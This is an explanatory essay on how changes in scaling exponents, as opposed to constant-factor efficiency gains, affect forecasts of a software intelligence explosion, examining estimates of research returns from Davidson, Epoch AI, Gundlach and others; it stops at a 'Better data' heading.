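# How changes in scaling exponents affect forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

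## Scaling exponents, constant-factor gains and the feedback loop

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve the algorithms and data used to build their successors, while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. AI companies have already begun to hand parts of their research to AI systems. Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

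Forecasting where this leads requires a measure of software quality, and the usual one is the amount of compute the software saves. The forecaster Tom Davidson's models represent software progress as a single number of this kind. But a discovery can either reduce the compute needed for every training run by the same factor, whatever the run's size, or increase the performance gained from each extra unit of compute, so that the saving grows with the size of the run. On a graph of performance against compute, the first kind shifts the curve and the second makes it steeper. Does it matter which kind self-improving AI finds?

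### The scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions are on text it has not seen. Loss falls as the developer spends more training compute, which researchers count in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The fall follows a power law:

reducible loss = loss − floor = B × C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, B is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. The floor, or irreducible loss, is the error that remains however much compute the developer uses. It exists because text is partly unpredictable, and often several words could reasonably come next. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the floor as a property of the dataset, the same for every model trained on it. The paper puts the floor at 1.9 for its web text, and other groups have fitted values between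 about 1.7 and 2.0. Researchers have to subtract the floor before looking for a power law, because the raw loss flattens as it nears the floor and that flattening is easy to mistake for a worsening exponent.

Measured exponents are small. Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, whose curve is steeper than that of the older LSTM network. Other published values for Transformers reach about 0.15, though on different data. Ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.05, and about 13 percent with 0.06. A developer with the 0.05 exponent would need about 16 times the compute, instead of ten, to remove 13 percent. Because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, researchers prefer to express improvements in terms of compute.

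### Shifting the curve and tilting it

If both axes are logarithmic, the power law is a straight line with slope −a. Suppose a new method makes every training run behave as if it had k times the compute. Putting kC in place of C gives

B × (kC)^(−a) = (B × k^(−a)) × C^(−a)

A constant-factor gain leaves the exponent unchanged and reduces only the constant in front, so the line shifts sideways by a factor of k. One example is Muon, a recent rule for updating a model's weights during training. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Muon improved compute efficiency by 40 percent over the standard rule at every scale tested.

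Raising the exponent from a to a' changes the slope of the line, so the new line crosses the old one exactly once, at a level of compute called the crossover, C×. The new method is worse than the old one below C× and better above it. A discovery that also shifts the line can be treated the same way, because the shift only changes the value of C×.

Both methods reach the same reducible loss at C×. As a fraction of that loss, the old method's reducible loss at compute C is (C/C×)^(−a) and the new method's is (C/C×)^(−a'). We can convert the gap between them into compute in two natural ways.

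One is to hold compute fixed. A developer spends C on the new method, and we ask how much the old method would have needed to do equally well. Setting the two losses equal gives an answer of C× × (C/C×)^(a'/a). Dividing by the compute actually spent gives

gain at fixed compute = (C/C×)^(a'/a − 1)

This is the factor by which effective compute rises. In a newsletter essay on software progress, the research group Epoch AI defines effective compute as actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. It is the amount of compute the developer would need to get the same result with the old method.

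The other way is to hold performance fixed. Start from what the old method achieves with C, and ask how little the new method needs to match it. The answer is C× × (C/C×)^(a/a'), so compute falls by

gain at fixed performance = (C/C×)^(1 − a/a')

Gundlach and colleagues call this the compute-equivalent gain, but their definition allows it to be any function of compute, whether or not it comes from a change of exponent.

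The table works through the case a = 0.05 and a' = 0.06. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual system.

| Compute relative to the crossover | Gain at fixed compute | Gain at fixed performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 10^4 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10^8 | 40 | 22 |

The two columns differ because they start from different methods. At 100 times the crossover, the new method performs as well as the old one would at 251 times. Putting 251 into the fixed-performance formula also gives 2.5. The two measures are therefore consistent, but quoting one as the other gives an error of nearly a factor of two at the bottom of the table. This problem doesn't arise with a constant-factor gain, because both measures equal k at every scale.

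The gain from a better exponent depends on how far a run's compute is above the crossover, the point where the two scaling lines meet. A small academic experiment at 10^17 FLOP uses roughly 10^8 times less compute than a run at 10^25 FLOP, which Chen and colleagues call the budget of a modern pretraining run. If the lines cross at 10^17 FLOP, the better exponent multiplies effective compute by 40 at 10^25 FLOP. If they cross at 10^25 FLOP, it gives no gain there yet, and the method would perform worse than the existing one when a developer tested it on small models.

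Telling the two kinds of gain apart requires training at several scales and plotting the compute saving at each. A flat line means a constant-factor gain, and a steadily rising one suggests a better exponent. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a hypothetical example. A method that halves the compute needed at 10^15 FLOP might still halve it at 10^25, or might cut it a thousandfold, and a test at the small scale alone cannot show which.

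Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test on changes to the Transformer. One of their methods starts with a shallower network and copies its middle layers partway through training. Compared with a standard Transformer, it needed 1.30 times less compute at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 times less at 10^20. Making the standard network deeper saved a constant 1.08 times. By the fixed-performance formula, the rise from 1.30 to 1.55 implies an exponent about 4 percent higher, a much smaller increase than the 20 percent in the table. They then trained a larger model, with eight times the compute of any run used in the fit, and its loss was slightly better than predicted. That is decent evidence that the slope changed. Their projected saving of 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP is less well supported, because it extrapolates almost four orders of magnitude further. The result is also sensitive to tuning. Another of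 their variants lost its exponent advantage when they trained it with settings tuned for the standard Transformer.

A saving can grow with scale even if the exponent doesn't change. Developers once followed a flawed rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the saving from correcting this rule first shrinks with scale and then grows. A scale-dependent gain is any improvement whose saving grows with scale. A better exponent is one kind, and the two formulas apply only to that kind.

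### The feedback loop

Once AI systems make up the research workforce, better software can feed back into research by making that workforce larger or more capable. A discovery that cuts the compute needed to run a model lets the same chips run more copies of it, and one that cuts the compute needed for training lets them produce a more capable model, and so a better researcher.

Write S for the level of software and L for the amount of research labour. Most models of the loop, including the one in Chan and colleagues, use a law from the economics of innovation:

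growth rate of S = constant × L^p × S^(−β)

The parameter p measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research labour. If p is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the pace. The philosopher Toby Ord traces the law to the economist Charles Jones. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Jones expected p to be at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call stepping on toes. The parameter β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, an effect known as fishing out.

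Now suppose that AI does all the research and hardware is fixed. Chan and colleagues, like Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, take research labour to be proportional to S. Putting S in place of L gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(p − β)

When S doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β. If p is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the last. If p and β are equal, the doublings arrive at a steady rate. If p is smaller, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

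The condition for progress to accelerate can be written as r > 1, where r = p/β measures the returns to software research. If the number of human researchers grows steadily, software improves at a constant pace when the extra labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty. By the law above, that happens when S grows p/β times as fast as L, so r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Epoch AI's version, r is 1 if doubling the effort doubles compute efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples it. In the automated loop, each doubling of software supplies one doubling of labour, which is more than enough to keep up the pace if r is above 1.

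Chan and colleagues average Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research and get p = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half. These inputs are rough, since the 90 percent intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three subfields. A p of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to reconcile with the "stepping on toes" effect, where researchers duplicate each other's work.

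The assumption that labour rises in proportion to S is probably the shakiest step. It is natural when better software means more copies of the same AI. When it means a more capable AI, forecasters have to decide how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, and Chan and colleagues admit that a proportional exchange rate is questionable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such exchange rates imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading figure behind OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper estimates separate returns for capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do, and for efficiency, meaning research output per unit of compute. Its central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency looks like the tighter constraint,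 but both ranges of uncertainty extend below 1. Chan and colleagues also point out that existing estimates of r use efficiency in training models, while the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on efficiency in running them.

An r above 1 does not mean that progress becomes infinite, although the equation taken literally has S reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord argues that each trip around the loop takes some time, because someone has to design, train and deploy the next system. Unless that time shrinks towards zero, growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually in any case, as software runs into physical limits. (Ord also uses the letter r, for 1 + p − β. His quantity passes 1 at the same point as p/β but generally has a different value.)

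The scaling exponent a and the returns r are easy to confuse, since both are exponents that describe how much one gets from putting in more. The exponent a is a property of a training method. It measures how much loss falls when a developer uses more compute with that method, and researchers estimate it by training models of several sizes. The returns r are a property of the research process. They measure how much better the methods become when more research goes into finding them, and researchers estimate them from the historical record of research effort and progress. The value r = 1 separates a loop that speeds up from one that slows down, while a has no comparable threshold. Raising a from 0.05 to 0.06 improves the software by an amount that depends on how far the developer's runs lie above the crossover, but we can't infer from that change alone how hard the next improvement will be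 to find. A company could keep discovering better exponents and still have r below 1, if each took enough additional research to find.

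## The Davidson models: software progress as one number

Tom Davidson's forecasts do not include a scaling exponent. He measures every kind of discovery by the number of doublings it adds to S, the level of software.

Davidson's first model of this sort appeared in a 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. It measures progress in effective compute, so doubling software efficiency improves the AI a developer can train as much as doubling physical compute does. It also includes hardware research, growing spending on chips and a period in which AI automates only part of the work. The model sets p at 0.7 to allow for researchers duplicating each other's efforts, which means that doubling the research workforce makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. Davidson's two 2025 papers for Forethought hold hardware fixed and examine how far software could progress alone.

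### The case for a single quantity

Software progress includes new architectures, cleaner data, fine-tuning, prompting and much else, so a forecaster needs a common unit for all of it. One unit that researchers can measure is compute saved. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Gains in capability are harder to express as compute saved, but Forethought counts an improvement as one doubling of S if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would.

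Using one number also lets forecasters estimate the effect of better software from experiments that vary compute, if software and compute affect capability only through their product. The evidence on compute is fairly good. Cunningham and colleagues note that capability has risen by roughly equal steps with each doubling of training compute, over many orders of magnitude.

If hardware is fixed and the largest possible training run stays at 10^25 FLOP, a better exponent that multiplies effective compute by 40 at that scale gives the developer the same model capabilities as a constant-factor gain of 40. The resulting models would do the next round of research equally well. The difference between the two gains matters only if the developer trains at other scales, or if the new exponent changes the value of later discoveries.

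### Why the returns might exceed 1

Daniel Eth and Davidson made the argument for r above 1 in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They start with a toy example that begins with one AI researcher. Each researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The first case corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the second to about 1.7.

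Eth and Davidson's main empirical evidence is Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which puts r at 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjust for two factors these figures leave out. Fine-tuning and similar methods multiply the gains from better training, which might double r, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess after these adjustments is roughly 1 to 4. Both doublings are judgement calls, and they account for much of the gap between that guess and the threshold.

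They cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. One reason is that researchers need compute for experiments. The other is that researchers could find easy ideas each time hardware growth let them design algorithms at a scale nobody had tried before, and they lose that source of ideas when hardware is fixed.

Eth and Davidson give several replies to the worry about experiments. For example, better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can extrapolate from small runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The extrapolation reply is weaker for scale-dependent gains, because small runs can miss them.

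Progress can still be fast at first if r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

### Simulating the explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, bases a forecast on this argument. The simulation begins when AI has fully automated AI research, which Davidson and Houlden define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while compute for training and experiments stays constant.

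The speed-up in software progress is much smaller than 900, because compute is fixed and parallel researchers duplicate work. In a simple version of the model, faster thinking multiplies the pace by 5.5 and having more researchers multiplies it by 2.8, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easier improvements by then.

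From there, progress follows the research law. Davidson and Houlden set p at 0.3, the product of 0.6 for duplicated effort and 0.5 for labour's share in research, with experimental compute making up the other half. Their median r is 1.2, so β is 0.25. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β − p) times as long as the one before, or about 97 percent as long, so progress accelerates very mildly.

It also doesn't last, because the model has a ceiling. As software approaches the ceiling, r falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero. Davidson and Houlden put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system. They estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 FLOP and assume that the first such system takes 10^28. Matching human learning would therefore gain about 4 orders of magnitude, which they widen to a range of 2 to 6. They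 then add 4 to 10 more for better data and better learning algorithms than the brain has. They say this part involves "a fair amount of guesswork".

The Davidson models measure the distance to the ceiling at fixed compute, but the historical doubling times they use for software mostly measure gains at fixed performance. The two measures differ when the scaling exponent improves, and the models cannot convert one into the other.

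Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of values from these ranges and ran the model on each. At least three years of AI progress fitted into one year in about 60 percent of runs, and at least ten years in about 20 percent. Within four months, at least three years of progress occurred in about 40 percent of runs and at least ten years in about 10 percent. "Years of progress" here means progress at recent rates from compute and software combined. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent progress, so three years of combined progress requires six years' worth of software gains.

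The first result depends heavily on the initial speed-up. If software progress jumped to eight times its recent pace and stayed there, a year would bring eight years' worth of software gains, or four years of overall progress. So at the median settings, r mostly determines whether the pace is sustained. Ten years of overall progress in one year would require 20 years' worth of software gains, and therefore either an unusually large initial jump or sustained acceleration.

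Two variants of the model give similar results. Allowing for the time needed to retrain each new system from scratch changes the probabilities by only a couple of percentage points. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to about 32 percent in the version where automation arrives gradually, but Davidson and Houlden also used a higher r and a more distant ceiling in that version.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

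The median r of 1.2 is close to Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition, but only because several large adjustments nearly cancel out.

| Median r | Adjustment | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Starting point | Growth of training efficiency in image recognition, compared with growth in researchers |
| 2.8 | Doubled, because efficient training also yields more capable AI | Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, human productivity studies 2.5 |
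| 4 | Raised by 45 percent for fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods | Judgement |
| 3 | Lowered by a quarter, because compute for experiments stops growing | Judgement |
| 1.7 | Multiplied by 9/16, because the scale of hardware is fixed | Two doubling times for image recognition |
| 1.2 | Lowered by 0.5, because ideas will be harder to find by 2030 | An r that falls steadily to zero over ten orders of magnitude |

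Davidson and Houlden then widen the estimate by a factor of three in each direction, giving a range of 0.4 to 3.6. About 58 percent of that range is above 1 on the logarithmic scale they use.

Lowering r from 3 to 1.7 is the model's only allowance for scale-dependent gains. Researchers may have been picking easy ideas at each new hardware scale, in which case the historical record overstates what they would have found at one scale. To estimate by how much, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months, based on a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance. OpenAI's figure excludes improvements that only help larger and better models. If software progress without such improvements is 9/16 as fast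 for the same research effort, r should be 9/16 as large.

The reasoning is sensible, but the evidence for the 9/16 correction is weak. It is a ratio between the results of two studies that used different methods, covered different years, and did not examine language models. Holding performance fixed is also different from holding hardware fixed. As algorithms improved, the training runs that OpenAI compared got 44 times smaller. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep training at the largest scale it could, where scale-dependent gains are larger than in small runs, so the right correction might be milder than 9/16. Researchers who attribute most past software gains to growing compute think it should be much harsher.

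Without this ratio, the same procedure would give a median r of about 2.1 and a range of 0.7 to 6.3, and the chance that progress accelerates would rise from 58 percent to about 84 percent.

The model also applies the correction only once, as a discount on r before the simulation starts, and doesn't represent changes in the scaling exponent a. Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in recent years. They acknowledge that this could be too optimistic, if developers have to spend a lot of compute on generating good data, or too pessimistic, if AI finds architectures that scale better. They discount r because some past gains depended on growing scale, but they don't raise it to account for future discoveries that would make each doubling of compute worth more.

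### Compute as a research input

Ho and Whitfill are more sceptical about the estimates of r themselves. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, they used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their three central estimates, which Chan and colleagues averaged, are all above 1, with the highest for language models. But the intervals are wide, and papers are a poor measure of effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to image recognition research that a count of language papers leaves out.

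Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, built from OpenAI's own staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight among the inputs, because it made up roughly that share of research spending. Dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the weighted growth rate of the inputs gives returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold before any correction for fixed hardware. This measure is incomplete too, because it leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Counting academia, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly, would raise the estimate.

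These figures describe the returns when labour and compute grow together, but in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows. If labour accounts for a third of the research input, r, which here means the returns to labour alone, is a third as large. Ho and Whitfill conclude that this puts all their estimates of r below 1.

Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller cut for the same problem, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the stock of chips, so the number of experiments that size that researchers can run hasn't grown much. On this view, past progress happened without much growth in the number of the most valuable experiments, so freezing hardware would slow progress only a little. Ho and Whitfill instead treat all research compute as an input that has been growing fast. The disagreement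 is over how much of past progress came from the growing number of smaller experiments, and nobody has good data on that. If a threefold cut replaced the step from 4 to 3, the rest of the chain would give a median r of about 0.5, and the chance of acceleration would fall to roughly 20 percent.

Both calculations still assume that enough extra labour can always make up for missing compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate from company data how well labour can replace compute. If it is a poor enough substitute, adding labour can speed up progress only to a limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a standard formula with such a limit, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times.

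### A newer model with the same single number

The September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues treats the feedback loop more generally. It separates software efficiency from AI capability, and capability at AI research from capability in the wider economy, but it does not separate better exponents from constant-factor gains. Its main model represents efficiency as one number, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability.

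In that model, progress sustains its own acceleration if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the returns to research effort, the amount of research effort that a more capable AI adds, and the capability that better software adds. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Acceleration then sustains itself if each point on the index raises research productivity by more than 15 percent. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is probably too high, and even that amounts to only about 9 percent a point. The feedback was therefore too weak to sustain acceleration over that period, though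 Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Treating software progress as one number is a problem for the third quantity, how capability responds to better software. Cunningham and colleagues have no direct measurement of this, so they use capability's response to more compute. They acknowledge that the substitution works only if software gains are the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that the gains are larger at the frontier, where training efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale.

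An appendix shows how much could depend on this. Normally, capability is proportional to S × C, where C is training compute, and software can raise it without limit even if C is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

capability = min(S, C) × C

Here, better software raises capability only until S reaches C. After that, capability stays at C² until the developer gets more compute, so an automated research effort on fixed hardware could keep improving its algorithms without raising capability any further.

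They also give a reason to doubt this outcome. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because those were the runs they expected to do. They had little reason to look for algorithms that would only help at scales they could never reach, and they couldn't have tested them. AI researchers working with fixed compute might instead look for ways to get more out of the runs they could afford, as academic groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. If it worked well enough, rapid self-improvement would still be possible, but its speed would be hard to predict from a rate of progress measured while compute was growing.

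A better exponent could enter the model through one term, which measures whether the capability gained from each further improvement in software rises or falls as software gets better. Discoveries that made later improvements worth more would make this term positive, and capabilities could then accelerate more easily. Cunningham and colleagues set it near zero because capability has risen steadily with compute, but applying that evidence to software requires the same doubtful substitution.

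## The objection that past gains came from growing compute

Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16 implies that a little under half of past software progress depended on growing hardware. When they chose it, the leading study of language models had looked for changes in the scaling exponent and found almost none.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months). Its main model treats all progress as constant-factor gains, which multiply the effective size of every model and of its training data by a fixed amount each year.

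Ho and colleagues tested whether algorithmic progress had changed the scaling exponents. A version of their model in which progress came only from changing exponents predicted held-out results about as well as versions with no algorithmic progress at all. In another version, which allowed both changing exponents and constant-factor gains, the constant-factor gains dominated. They concluded that changes in the exponents had been negligible and left them out.

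The test could easily have missed a real change in the exponents. It allowed only for a smooth drift, but a new architecture changes the exponent all at once. In the appendix's formula, the drift also depends on the logarithm of the calendar year, which rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023. Unless the code counted years differently, the exponents could barely change. Another version of the model, with separate exponents for Transformers, predicted the data nearly as well as the main model. Newer models in the historical record also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate yearly gains from gains that grow with size.

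### Retraining the old models

Gundlach and colleagues took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, undid modern refinements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute each reversal required. Most had saved little. A newer activation function reduced compute by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 5 percent. Changing where the network normalises its signals reduced it by a factor of 1.87.

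The refinements also overlap, so multiplying their separate gains overstates the combined effect nearly threefold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T. At about 10^15 FLOP, a Transformer with all the refinements was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, raises the total gain to 76-fold. By comparison, Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

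To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers therefore raised the exponent much more than the refinements since 2017 did. By the formula for gains at fixed compute, the older Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows in proportion to C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where Gundlach and colleagues place the 2023 frontier, the advantage is a factor of about 1,300.

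Developers did not get all of that gain at first. Many followed Kaplan scaling, a flawed rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which at this scale reduces the gain by a factor of 3.7. The Chinchilla paper corrected the rule in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer and 3.7 to the correction. The gain from the correction grows with scale because Kaplan's rule put too much of each increase in compute into larger models, which worsened the shortage of training data. The new rule ended the shortage, but loss still falls with model size and with data at the same rates as before, so the scaling exponents did not improve.

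Constant-factor gains multiply this by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to compare them on a log scale, where 88 percent of the total is scale-dependent, with 72 percent from the Transformer and 16 percent from the Chinchilla correction.

The total is much less certain than the finding that the slopes differ. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates them by five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930, and the abstract still gives that number. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs. However, an earlier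 study of speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers, and the two scale-dependent changes make up most of the total in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### Too much credit for research

If training compute grows fourfold a year and nobody discovers a better algorithm, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM still rises about 1.6-fold a year, because the training runs get bigger. Anyone measuring software against an LSTM will record this as progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers.

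Anson Ho, first author on the 2024 study, applied this point to the intelligence explosion in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI. If part of the measured growth in software efficiency came from scaling up a few existing methods, some of the gains attributed to research were due to larger training runs. The true r is then lower than the measured one, and a fully automated loop is less likely to accelerate. Ho notes that existing models include research labour, and sometimes experimental compute, as inputs, but none includes larger training runs as a source of software progress.

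Ho also makes a correction in the other direction, which Ho expects to raise r several-fold. The estimates of r assume that software efficiency improves threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is now tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Since r is a ratio of growth rates, going from threefold to tenfold a year would by itself multiply r by about 2.1. Even that may be too high, because Ho isn't sure that progress was this fast before post-training took off. Multiplying Davidson and Houlden's r by 2.1 would also count some of these gains twice, because their calculation already includes a 45 percent increase for fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods.

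After looking into the question, Ho came to think a software intelligence explosion is less likely, but doesn't think compute bottlenecks rule it out. Ho gives roughly a 15 percent chance to an extreme version with five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

Defenders of the explosion argument now accept the criticism in principle. In the supplement to their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues, including Davidson and Eth, write that rapid compute growth would bias estimates of r upward, and they cite the Transformer as an example. They also list reasons why r could be higher than measured, such as that most estimates omit post-training and tools.

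Davidson and Houlden's headline calculation doesn't correct for the bias. It uses an r of about 1.4, which would fall below 1 if compute growth accounted for more than 28 percent of measured software progress. Their correction factor of 9/16 would reduce r to 0.78, although they would apply it only after raising r to account for the omissions.

### The break-even correction

Davidson and Houlden's chain of adjustments shows how strong the correction must be to change their forecast. Write f for the fraction of past software progress that would have happened with hardware fixed. Their median is then

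r = 3 × f × 0.7

The 3 is their estimate before this correction, and the 0.7 allows for ideas becoming harder to find by 2030. With f = 9/16, or about 0.56, r is about 1.2. It drops below 1 if f is below 1/2.1, or about 0.48, which is only slightly lower. That would mean growing hardware accounted for more than 52 percent of past progress, compared with the 44 percent Davidson and Houlden assume.

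Subtracting the 88 percent of past gains that Gundlach and colleagues call scale-dependent would leave f at 0.12 and r at 0.25. Even the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, three times the median, would then be below 1, so acceleration would be impossible in their model.

This would be a mistake, because developers who adopt a steeper method immediately get its full gain at their current scale. They need more compute only to make the gain grow further. A company that already had 2023's largest training budget in 2012 and never increased it would have got the entire 3,360-fold improvement from better algorithms, as long as somebody had discovered them. For that company, f would be 1, even though 88 percent of the improvement is scale-dependent.

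The appropriate f therefore depends on the scale at which hardware stops growing. Forethought did a version of this calculation for language models, using figures from the first version of the Gundlach paper. Efficiency improved 21,400-fold by 2025 as compute grew, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, with a doubling time of about 13 months instead of seven. The ratio of the logarithms of these two gains gives an f of 0.51. The table shows the results of Davidson and Houlden's formula for this and several other values of f, and the last column uses their threefold range on either side of the median.

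| How to calculate the correction | f | Median r | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the whole scale-dependent share | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Hold compute at 10^16 FLOP | 0.37 | 0.8 | 38% |
| Hold compute at 10^18 FLOP | 0.51 | 1.1 | 53% |
| Davidson and Houlden's image recognition ratio | 0.56 | 1.2 | 58% |
| Count the Transformer's gain only at its 2017 scale | 0.6 | 1.3 | 61% |
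| Hold compute at the 2023 frontier | 1 | 2.1 | 84% |

The second row compares Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 20-fold progress at 10^16 FLOP with their 3,360-fold total. The fifth row gives the share of the total that needed no further growth in compute. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer was already about 91 times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale where it first appeared. On a log scale, that is 51 percent of that version's 6,930-fold total, and constant-factor gains add roughly another 10 percent. The true share would be somewhat higher, because part of the Chinchilla correction also took effect immediately.

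The fifth row is probably the closest match to an intelligence explosion, because it measures a discovery's immediate worth to a developer whose training runs are already at the frontier. But it depends almost entirely on one discovery, the switch to Transformers. Without that switch, progress at fixed compute was far slower, and a single event in a decade is a poor guide to how often AI researchers would find another. The next steep method might also start to outperform the old one only just below frontier compute. It would then be worth little when discovered, and the low rows of the table would be better guides. All these values also put evidence from language models into a chain that starts with image recognition.

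The confounding that Ho describes is therefore real, but the evidence doesn't settle whether r is above or below the threshold. It does make the uncorrected 84 percent chance of acceleration hard to defend, since that figure requires every past discovery to have given as large a gain when it was introduced as it did at the 2023 frontier.

### Better data

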